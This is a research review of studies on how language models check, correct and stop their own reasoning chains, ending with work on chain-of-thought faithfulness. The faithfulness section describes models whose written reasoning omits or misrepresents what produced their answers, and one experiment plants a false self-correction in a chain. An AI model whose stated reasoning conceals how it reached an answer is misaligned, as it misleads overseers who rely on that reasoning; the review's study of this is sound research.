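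Their other experiments also concern how a chain begins. When GPT-4 supplied the first step, with at most one equation, Mistral's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 49.5%. In their own method, QuestCoT, the model first writes a question about how to start, such as how many years someone has been on holiday. This raised Mistral's accuracy to 45.5%. Both changes help the model write a good chain, but the experiments don't test whether it can recognise one.

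### Early attempts at self-assessment

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. They found that larger models could do this reasonably well on many tasks. Later studies had less encouraging results on whether models could find or correct mistakes in a chain of reasoning.

*Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes a Google study that separated these two skills. PaLM 2 wrote chains of thought for five kinds of task, and human labellers marked the first logical mistake in each chain, except in one task, where a program did it. The labellers agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then asked several GPT models to find the mistake, and the best of them was right 52.9% of the time. This is well above chance, since a chain has many steps, but the mistakes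 were simple and unambiguous. The models' verdicts also could not be used to sort right answers from wrong ones, since treating a chain as wrong whenever a model reported a mistake worked little better than calling every chain wrong.

The models corrected answers better when they were given the location of the mistake. The researchers sampled eight replacements for the labelled step, picked one that differed from the original and let the model finish the chain from there. This corrected more answers than it spoiled. Replacing a random step corrected fewer and spoiled more, so knowing the location helped.

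Some recent models still have difficulty locating mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested models on PRMBench, a collection of reasoning chains with labelled errors. Their scores for finding the first error ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 in different settings. Telling the models the correct final answer did not consistently help, and it lowered one of the scores for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, from 0.77 to 0.72. These figures come from a different test and can't be compared directly with the 52.9%.

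Researchers have also asked models to correct their own answers without outside information, such as a test result or a hint that something is wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which the model answers a question and then criticises its answer. The model then receives the question, its answer and the criticism, with instructions to fix any errors found or else keep its original logic. According to *AhaPro* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of self-correction is unreliable and can lead models to change correct answers.

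A small tendency to change right answers can cancel out many successful corrections. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then, on review, changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers, so it must correct 8 of its 20 wrong ones, or 40%, to get back to 80. The more accurate the model is at first, the harder this becomes. Tyen reports that two self-correction methods of the time, Reflexion and RCI, lowered accuracy in this way.

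### A model's own answers and other models' answers

Reasoning models check their work far more often than the models in those early studies did, and this has changed what a separate check can add. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 37 freely available models on nine sets of questions. Each model judged its own answers and those of models from the same and other families. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right.

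Checking answers helped least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from models in another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Reasoning training widened the gap between checking their own answers and checking those of other models, because it reduced the benefit of self-checking and made the Qwen models better at judging other models' answers.

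This measure pools all the problems, so a judge can raise its score merely by rejecting answers to hard ones. The generation-verification gap doesn't have this weakness. The measured benefits of judging other families' answers may therefore be too high. The same weakness makes the result for a model's own answers more convincing, since even sensing which problems were hard would have raised the score.

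Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do much of the checking while solving the problem. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, any remaining mistakes are ones the model has already missed at least once, and asking it to look again is unlikely to help. The models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

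A preference for familiar solutions would explain part of this, but probably not all. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. The models favoured their own answers, on average more strongly when those answers were wrong. A general preference for their own style should have affected right and wrong answers about equally.

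*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a worse result for choosing among several answers. On competition mathematics, a model that scored 12 of its own candidates did essentially no better than majority voting. When three independently trained models each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates, their solutions made it possible to pick the right answer whenever it was among the candidates. The paper concludes that a model can't judge between its own candidates. This is too strong, because the majority vote that the model failed to beat already contains a good deal of information about which answer is right. The other three models also solved the problem themselves, so their success is better evidence of the value of independent solutions than of how well models judge a solution they are shown.

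A model's judgment also depends on how the question is asked. *V1* (2026) found that models often give high scores to plausible wrong solutions when they see them one at a time, and that they select better when they compare solutions in pairs. It tested this with gpt-oss-20b on programming problems for which the model had written both right and wrong solutions, so difficulty can't explain the improvement. A reasoning model in the middle of a chain usually has one candidate and little to compare it with, so its situation is closer to judging solutions one at a time, the less reliable method.

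Training can also improve judgement. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to say whether their own solutions were correct. These models then solved problems about as well as models trained only to solve them, and with much shorter chains. The paper attributes the shorter chains to better recognition of when an answer needs checking. That would be relevant to answer loss, but the chains might also be shorter just because training rewarded the models only for verdicts.

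### The same mistake under two names

It is hard to compare a model's treatment of its own mistakes with its treatment of others', because the mistakes themselves are usually different. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, solved this by using the same mistake twice. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. Tsui calls the difference the "self-correction blind spot":

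blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when a mistake is in the user's message and 20% when it is in the model's own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The mistakes ranged from trivial ones to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

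The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they judged the mistakes to be right. A user's message calls for a response, but a model may end its own reply once it contains an answer because the reply looks finished. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With it, DeepSeek-V3 went from reaching the right answer 56.7% of the time to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528.

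Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train chat models, most of which contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction, while the examples used to train reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 of these reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most reasoning models have only a small blind spot, and a few recover from their own mistakes more often than from the user's. One exception is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which on the trivial questions recovered from 91% of the user's mistakes but only 46% of its own.

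Steering also changed how often models corrected themselves. Tsui took the average difference between the hidden states in the two versions and subtracted it while the model was processing a mistake in its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this generally led to more corrections, while random changes of the same size mostly had little effect. The subtracted difference represents whose turn the text belongs to rather than whether the text is right, so the result is evidence about what triggers a correction, not about the correctness signal that probes are used to detect.

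The 64.5% figure applies to mistakes that someone else inserted. When Tsui moved models' real mistakes into the user's message, so that they appeared to come from someone else, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, whose reasoning models often corrected themselves while solving but judged their final answers poorly.

Every answer in this benchmark is wrong, so a model that rejected every answer could score very well. The same tendency could make it abandon right answers. To study answer loss, we need to test what a model does when the text it is continuing contains the right answer.

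### Inserting the correct solution

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted correct solutions into the reasoning of three models working on the 2024 AIME problems. Two were R1-Distill models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The third, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. Each model first wrote a normal chain of thought. For each place where "wait" or "alternatively" appeared, the researchers cut the chain there, added "Alternatively," and the full correct solution, including the answer, and let the model continue as if the solution were part of its own reasoning.

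If the models had recognised the solution, they could have given its answer and stopped, but they often wrote much more and sometimes questioned or dropped the solution. All three models did this, though the amount of extra text depended heavily on the problem. On four problems, R1-Distill-Llama-70B needed fewer than 2,000 extra tokens on average to accept the answer, but on others it needed far more, even when it eventually accepted the answer.

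Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted the inserted answer overall. Their most striking result, that a model "almost always" finished with a wrong answer despite having the solution, describes only DeepScaleR-1.5B on a single problem, which they call pathological. On one especially hard problem, none of the three models reached the right answer with any confidence. One response accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution, with the words "I think the initial calculation of 315 might be correct".

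Their main measurement, the number of extra tokens, shows delay rather than rejection. A model that checks an unfamiliar solution and then accepts it has still recognised it. The solution may also have been hard to follow, because it appeared abruptly in the middle of a different approach and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not understand a proof it couldn't have written. In two cases, DeepScaleR consistently accepted the solution only when it came late in the chain, after about 17 attempts, which suggests that earlier work sometimes helped it follow the argument. A stronger test would also insert equally polished wrong solutions, to check whether the model accepts whatever it finds in its chain.

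*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found similar behaviour on mathematics problems. Even when a model was given reasoning that already contained the right answer, it often rejected that answer and turned to a wrong approach. This makes it less likely that the result depends on how Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues inserted their solutions.

A model may also judge a passage well when asked about it and still be misled by it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this in R1-Distill models. When asked to classify passages of reasoning, most of the models identified irrelevant ones as unhelpful with high accuracy. But when researchers put irrelevant passages at the start of the models' own reasoning and let the models continue from there, their performance on the problems fell sharply.

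## When stopping early would help, and by how much

A model that has reached a right answer can stop there or keep reasoning. Zhou and colleagues analyse this choice by comparing two probabilities at the same point in a chain. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that the model is correct if forced to answer at that point, and finish accuracy is the probability that its final answer is correct if it carries on. They call these the "commitment" and the "verdict". Stopping improves accuracy exactly when stop-now accuracy is higher.

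In their example, two chains both have a finish accuracy of 50%, but the answer available now would be right 75% of the time in one chain and 25% in the other. Stopping now would raise accuracy by 25 points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second. Someone who knew only the finish accuracy could not tell the two chains apart.

When a model guesses the right answer and then loses it by guessing again, stopping early would not help on average. If a model guesses afresh each time on a question with four options, its accuracy is 25% whether it stops early or finishes, so no stopping rule could improve it without the answer key.

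### Why a forecast of the final answer is not enough

Several methods described earlier estimate finish accuracy. Sampling many continuations from a partial solution does so directly, and Yuan and colleagues trained their probes to predict how chains end. Stopping the model when such a forecast is about to fall may not be enough.

But no one can predict a fall in an exact forecast. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and it is already clear that it will be 40% after the next paragraph. Then the chance of a right final answer is already 40%, and the forecast is wrong. An exact forecast can still rise or fall as the model writes, but the expected change is always zero, which makes the sequence of forecasts a martingale. This holds even when further reasoning tends to spoil the answer, because the forecast already includes the expected damage. A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that more reasoning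 is harmless.

Stop-now accuracy, by contrast, can have a predictable trend. At the end of the chain the current answer is the final answer, so the two accuracies must meet. Any gap between them now equals the change in stop-now accuracy that we should expect before the end, with the sign reversed:

π(t) − Φ(t) = −E[b(t) + b(t+1) + … + b(last step)]

Here π(t) is stop-now accuracy at step t, Φ(t) is finish accuracy, and b is the expected change in stop-now accuracy at each step. E averages over the ways the chain might continue from its current text. In the first chain of the example, the gap is 75 − 50 = 25 points, so continuing should lower accuracy by 25 points on average. In the second, the gap is −25 points, so continuing should raise it by 25 on average.

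Deciding whether to stop requires estimating both how accurate the current answer is likely to be and how accurate the answer would be if the model continued. If only accuracy matters, a candidate with a 60% chance of being right is worth keeping only if continuing would do worse. If saving tokens also matters, stopping can make sense even when continuing would be slightly more accurate, which is why Zhang and colleagues' correctness probe was useful for saving 24% of the tokens.

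### Continuing from a right answer

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. They took every chain in which forcing an answer at some point in the first 2,048 tokens gave the correct one, and cut it at the earliest such point, regardless of how the chain had ended. From each of the resulting 379 points, they sampled four new continuations with the same settings and the remaining token budget. The forced answer was correct at every point, so every wrong final answer was a loss caused by continuing.

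Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 stopping points. At least two lost it at 13 stopping points, including three where all four did.

At 12 of the points, the original chain had gone on to end in a wrong answer. New continuations from these 12 kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. The 12 therefore make up 3% of the points but nearly half of the cases where the right answer was lost. Chance in a single run can't explain such a difference.

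An earlier round of the experiment ran eight continuations from each of these 12 points. At four points, at least seven of the eight continuations kept the answer, so the original loss was probably bad luck. At six others, no more than two did, but at four of those six the model had not settled on the answer in the first place. When Zhou and colleagues sampled the immediate answer 16 times at those four points, instead of decoding it greedily, it was right only 38% to 62% of the time. At the remaining two it was right 81% and 100% of the time, yet at most one continuation in eight kept it. Those two are the clearest cases among the 12 of a model reliably abandoning an answer that it would have given if stopped.

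Zhou and colleagues also generated eight new chains for each of 367 problems of medium or high difficulty. In 100 of the 2,936 chains (3.4%), the model had a right answer early on but finished with a wrong one. These 100 chains made up 14% of those that ended wrong, and 40 of them came from ten problems. Another 249 chains had no right answer at any early checkpoint but ended right, so stopping all chains early would have lost more right answers than it saved.

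The rate was between 1.9% and 3.8% in single runs of five other models and on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. The rate depends somewhat on how often the researchers force an answer. On one set of 240 chains, checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of losses from five to seven.

### A false correction

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried to make the model give up a right answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted "Wait, I made an error earlier. Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be", followed by a wrong answer. Where possible, they used a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem in another run.

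When the model was forced to answer immediately after the insertion, it was right 32.2% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 64.4% of the time. But when it continued reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion, and with the suggested wrong answer 5.0% of the time. The chain still contained the work that had led to the right answer, which probably made the false claim easier to correct.

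Here stop-now accuracy fell sharply while finish accuracy hardly moved, so the right decision was to keep reasoning. A rule that stopped the model based on its current answer would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. The result also means that forced answers need careful interpretation, because right after the insertion the model may have just repeated the last answer in the text, as text-davinci-002 may have done with "house". So a change from right to wrong between two checkpoints doesn't always mean that the model has abandoned the right answer. In the main run of 367 chains, 40 changed from right to wrong at some checkpoint, but most of those changed back before the end.

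### Why accuracy can fall as chains get longer

Graphs of accuracy against chain length often slope downwards at long lengths. These graphs usually average over the chains still running at each length, and chains for problems the model finds easy tend to finish early, with right answers, and drop out of the average. The slope can therefore appear even if models don't spoil their answers by reasoning too much.

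Suppose four chains are still running after 1,000 tokens, and three would give the right answer if forced to answer then. Accuracy among the running chains is 75%. By 2,000 tokens, two of those three have finished, leaving one right chain and one wrong chain. Accuracy among the running chains has fallen by 25 points to 50%, although no chain has changed its answer.

Zhou and colleagues split any such fall into two parts. The first is the change in accuracy between the two lengths for the chains still running at the later length. The second is the accuracy of those same chains at the earlier length minus the accuracy of all the chains at that length. In the example, the two chains still running have 50% accuracy at both lengths, so the first part is zero. All four chains together have 75% accuracy at the earlier length, so the second part is 50 − 75 = −25 points.

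These are their figures for the 1.5B model, in percent and percentage points:

| Tokens | Chains still running | Accuracy | Change in the chains' answers | Change from chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 270 | 56.7 | | |
| 2,560 | 222 | 51.8 | +3.6 | −8.5 |
| 3,072 | 192 | 50.0 | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| 3,584 | 172 | 50.6 | +3.5 | −2.9 |
| 4,096 | 151 | 48.3 | −0.7 | −1.6 |

Average accuracy fell by 8.3 points, but the chains that kept going improved by 8.5. Apart from rounding, the columns add up to −8.3 = +8.5 − 16.8. For the 7B model in the same series, the split was −4.4 = +20.0 − 24.4. The chains still running improved in all 11 combinations of model, test and settings, though the improvement was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the one that ran to 16,384 tokens. These are net improvements, so they are compatible with the losses found by resampling.

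Zhou and colleagues found a similar result without forcing answers at intermediate points. When they sorted the 1.5B model's chains by total length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among chains that had ended on their own. Most of the decline came from chains that hit the token limit before the model finished. The official difficulty levels explained little of the decline, so "easy" here must mean easy for this model rather than rated easy by people.

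Comparing several answers to the same problem controls for difficulty. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites such a comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues. In 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that had received both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the error, since a chain that has gone wrong may run long because the model keeps trying to repair it.

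Ghosal and colleagues have also studied cases where more reasoning lowers accuracy. Their results need the same check, because some of the decline may come from selection if the averages at different lengths cover different chains. Selection of this kind can't explain the decline if every question receives the extra reasoning.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 "will spend more tokens to get better results" at its "extra" and "max" effort settings. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reportedly shows a lower pass rate at maximum effort than at the setting below it on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The decline could come from chance, from more runs reaching a limit, or from worse solutions. It can't come from easy tasks dropping out if the model attempted the same tasks at both settings.

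Even a real decline wouldn't show that the model had written a correct program and then spoilt it, because the two scores come from separate runs. To check this, researchers could save the program at intervals during a maximum-effort run, test each version, and compare its result with those of several continuations from the same point. Zhou and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for systems that repeatedly revise their own work, but they have not tried it.

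### What stopping rules could recover

Zhou and colleagues replayed various stopping rules on 110 chains from the 1.5B model and 80 from the 7B model. They charged each rule 48 tokens for every forced answer it used. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens:

| Rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let every chain run | 77.3 | 2,808 | 77.5 | 3,015 |
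| Perfect stopping | 79.1 | 1,713 | 80.0 | 1,836 |
| Stop when a trained network predicts that the answer has been getting worse | 74.5 | 2,624 | 73.8 | 2,767 |
| Take the most common forced answer | 71.8 | 3,087 | 65.0 | 3,315 |
| Stop when two forced answers in a row agree | 65.5 | 1,625 | 61.3 | 1,535 |

Perfect stopping uses the answer key to end a chain at the first checkpoint with a right answer, and lets the chain run if no checkpoint has one. No rule that only chooses where to stop, given the same chains and checkpoints, can be more accurate. Perfect stopping saves 39% of the tokens but raises accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one.

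These ceilings are imprecise because each set contained just two chains that had a right answer early and ended wrong, out of 110 chains in one set (1.8%) and 80 in the other (2.5%). The confidence intervals run from zero to 4.5 points and from zero to 6.2 points. The full sets of chains suggest a slightly higher ceiling, since 3.5% of the 1.5B model's chains and 3.4% of the 7B model's had a right answer at some checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. A usable stopping rule would gain less than these ceilings because it would have no answer key.

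The agreement rule saved 42% of the smaller model's tokens and 49% of the larger one's, but accuracy fell by about 12 and 16 points. A model can give the same wrong answer twice in a row, and stopping then removes its chance to correct it. The rule tested was a crude version, with checks 512 tokens apart. Two published rules that look for agreement between reasoning steps never took effect at their original settings because the checks were about ten times as far apart as the steps, so the replay doesn't rank those methods fairly.

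Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 rules and settings on the 1.5B model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The only clear gains in accuracy came from sampling several chains per problem, which used three to five times as many tokens. The small gain from the fragile-correctness probes on Gemma fits the same pattern.

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, report what looks like a much larger gain from ending chains selectively. They divided each chain at words such as "wait" and sampled ten immediate answers after each segment. They cut the chain at the first point where all ten were correct and added "Hmm, I think this is enough to derive the final answer." They kept the shortest correct completion out of four. Finally, they used Llama-3.3-70B to identify unhelpful segments and removed them if the answer stayed correct.

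This procedure corrected 15.6% of the wrong responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7.8% of those from DeepScaleR-1.5B. In Zhou and colleagues' repeated runs, the same R1-Distill model got 24% of the problems wrong, so correcting 15.6% of those would add 3.7 points to overall accuracy, close to the ceiling of about 3.5 from their full set of chains. The comparison is rough because An and colleagues used different problems and included wrong responses only where all four attempts had failed. Their procedure also needs the right answer in advance, so it can produce training examples but can't be applied to new questions.

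The low ceiling may not hold for larger models or other kinds of task. It comes from a recent preprint about mathematics problems, and the largest model in it has 8 billion parameters. Most of the chains were also limited to 4,096 tokens. In a separate run with a limit of 16,384, the loss rate was 3.3%, compared with 2.5% for the same chains cut off at 4,096. Only 12 of the 120 chains on AIME 2024 had an early right answer, and none of them lost it.

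### Training a model to write shorter chains

An and colleagues paired each of their edited chains with the longest unedited response to the same problem and trained the model to prefer the edited chain. They report accuracy up to 12% higher on mathematics tests, with responses cut from about 5,000 tokens to 3,000. After this training, the model needs no answer key or separate stopping rule.

Huang and colleagues start from the claim that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Their method, SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), develops several chains at once. At each stage the model writes several possible next steps for every chain. SAGE scores each extended chain by the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities:

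score = (1/k) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

Here k is the number of tokens so far, and p is the probability the model gave each token when generating it. SAGE keeps the chains with the highest scores and accepts a chain as complete when its latest step ends with the marker that closes the reasoning.

An early version that worked token by token scored 92% on 100 MATH-500 problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using an average of 2,609 tokens. Random sampling scored 84% and used 3,419. But the random sampling used a temperature of 1.0 without excluding unlikely tokens, and the same model scores 91.6% on all of MATH-500 in Huang and colleagues' main results. Much of the eight-point gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

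They also found that whenever the closing marker appeared in a chain this version kept, it was the top-ranked next token. They take this as a sign that the model is confident about stopping. But the method keeps chains made of probable tokens, so it favours chains in which the marker ranks highly. The experiment shows that a model can write good short chains and that its token probabilities help to find them, but not that the model recognises a right answer partway through an ordinary chain.

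SAGE-RL brings these shorter chains into reinforcement learning. In the ordinary methods, GRPO and GSPO, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Huang and colleagues used groups of eight and took two of the eight from SAGE. After training, the model answers with a single ordinary chain. These are the results with GRPO, as accuracy in percent and average response length in tokens:

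| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2 / 4,882 | 83.6 / 3,907 | 84.8 / 2,915 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.9 / 11,669 | 24.1 / 8,263 | 26.5 / 7,479 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6 / 3,871 | 92.0 / 3,219 | 93.0 / 2,141 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1 / 12,540 | 38.4 / 10,123 | 38.0 / 6,583 |
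| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4 / 5,640 | 93.6 / 4,470 | 95.0 / 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3 / 18,342 | 66.6 / 13,981 | 66.6 / 10,052 |

The middle column shows that ordinary training already shortens the responses and often improves accuracy. On AIME 2025, ordinary training accounts for 3.2 of the 5.6 points that the 1.5B model gained. Adding SAGE shortened the responses further in every row, but its effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. SAGE also made training the 1.5B model about 11% slower, at 30.2 hours instead of 27.1.

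The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* puts the average improvement from SAGE-RL at 2.1%, with 44.1% fewer tokens. It also says Qwen3-8B halved its response length on AIME 2025 without losing accuracy, but in Huang and colleagues' results, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0% for the version with responses of that length.

Some of the gains from SAGE-RL are well above the 1.8 to 2.5 points that perfect stopping achieved. The results don't conflict, because perfect stopping can recover only answers that an existing chain contains. If a model solves 60 problems out of 100 and passes through the right answer on three others, perfect stopping can raise its score to at most 63. Training changes the chains, so the model may also solve some of the other 37 problems. Even without training, SAGE can exceed that limit because it chooses between different chains.

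For the same reason, we can't infer from SAGE-RL's gains how many right answers the models had been losing. Huang and colleagues measured where the right answer first appeared, and before training more than half of the correct responses continued past that point. That extra reasoning was wasted, but it didn't lose the answer, since those responses still ended right. To find out whether the training also prevents losses, they would need to force answers at points along the chains, both before and after training, and compare how often a right answer turns into a wrong one.

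## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

In its written reasoning on the restaurant bill, text-davinci-002 added the eight children to the correct total of 35 dollars and answered 43. That addition is the obvious explanation for the wrong answer, but the explanation is right only if the written step led the model to 43. The same doubt applies to right answers, and to the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models write.

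### What faithfulness means

A chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), take this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), require a faithful chain to identify the factors that affected the answer and describe correctly how they led to it. The chain doesn't have to list every internal computation.

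Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing a chain is to a reader, and from logical validity, which is whether each step follows from the ones before. Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose two models answer this question:

- One has memorised that this triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm and would answer 30 whatever it wrote. It writes out the calculation above. The reasoning is valid but unfaithful, because the answer came from memory.
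- The other adds 5, 12 and 13, gets 32 by mistake, writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and answers 32. The reasoning is wrong but faithful, because the written mistake is what produced the answer.

Barez and colleagues also imagine a prompt that contains the wrong sum as a hint, which a model copies into its last step without saying so. Its chain could be identical to the second model's. Readers can't tell from the text which of the two happened, so researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too, but many don't. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning.

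Barez and colleagues list soundness, or correct reasoning, among four properties that they call jointly necessary for faithfulness. But they also say soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second statement fits the definition of faithfulness better. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right.

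Two of their other criteria are dependence, meaning that the answer results from the written reasoning, and completeness, meaning that the chain includes everything important that influenced the answer. A chain can meet one criterion and fail the other. Researchers mostly test dependence by editing the chain and completeness by editing the question.

### Editing the chain

Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chat model with 175 billion parameters. Its chains were short, averaging four sentences. They then edited the chains in four ways:

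- They cut the chain off after each sentence and forced an answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the remaining sentences are probably post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after the outcome was settled.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its text.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the beginning of the chain, and let the original model continue. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry information that a human reader would miss.
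- They replaced the whole chain with dots, much as Wei and colleagues had, to see whether extra computation alone would raise accuracy.

Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and dots did not raise it, although filler does help some later models.

Lanham and colleagues compared the answers after each edit with the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Their summary score for the first two tests is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged across all the points where they made the edit.

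| Questions | Cutting the chain off | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
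| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the AQuA questions but fewer than 10% in the last three sets. It generally changed fewer answers in sets where the model was more accurate without a chain, with TruthfulQA as the main exception.

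A chain can strongly affect a model's answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA the chain had the second-largest effect on the answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have turned almost as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On HellaSwag accuracy fell by 4.7 points, so at least 4.7% of answers went from right to wrong. In such cases the written reasoning may well produce the answer, including wrong answers to questions the model would have got right without it.

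Larger models depended less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. The same happened on addition problems, where dependence also fell as the sums got easier. But a model that can add 10 and 10 without writing anything will give the same answer whatever happens to its chain, even if the chain describes the addition accurately. Lanham and colleagues therefore go further than the test allows when they describe the lower dependence as less faithful reasoning in more capable models.

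One researcher on *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note on faithfulness, makes this objection in a comment below it. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning do not always occur together. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain when they strongly favoured it from the start, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their initial preference was weak.

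The comment's other complaint is that edited text is unlike anything the model would write, and that forcing an immediate answer gives the model no chance to point out the mistake. This is a fair worry about cutting chains off, but it applies less to the inserted mistakes in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, because the model wrote the rest of the chain before answering. However, they counted only whether the answer changed, so an unchanged answer could mean either that the model had ignored its text or that it had openly corrected the mistake.

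### Explained and unexplained corrections

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities by inserting errors into correct chains of thought and reading how the model continued. The chains came from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on arithmetic word problems, and each error changed a number that the final answer depended on. In one problem, three spiders have eight legs each, and the altered chain contains 3 × 8 = 22. If the model then writes "Oops, I made a mistake" and recalculates, its text explains the correction. If it continues with 24 legs and doesn't mention the error, the text doesn't explain where 24 came from.

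Yee and colleagues call the first kind of recovery faithful and the second unfaithful. Their definition of faithful reasoning is a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to logical validity than to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. An explained correction could still be a poor description of how the model found the mistake. These are the results on GSM8K, as percentages of all responses, for numbers that were too high by 1 or by 101:

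| Model | Off by 1, explained | Off by 1, unexplained | Off by 101, explained | Off by 101, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 | 28 | 81 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 65 | 2 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 29 | 7 | 72 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, but only GPT-4 usually explained the correction. An unexplained recovery is clear evidence that the written reasoning leaves something out, because following it literally would lead to a different answer. It's weaker evidence that the model ignored the reasoning as a whole. The number of spiders, three, is still in the question, and the model may have redone one multiplication without writing it down.

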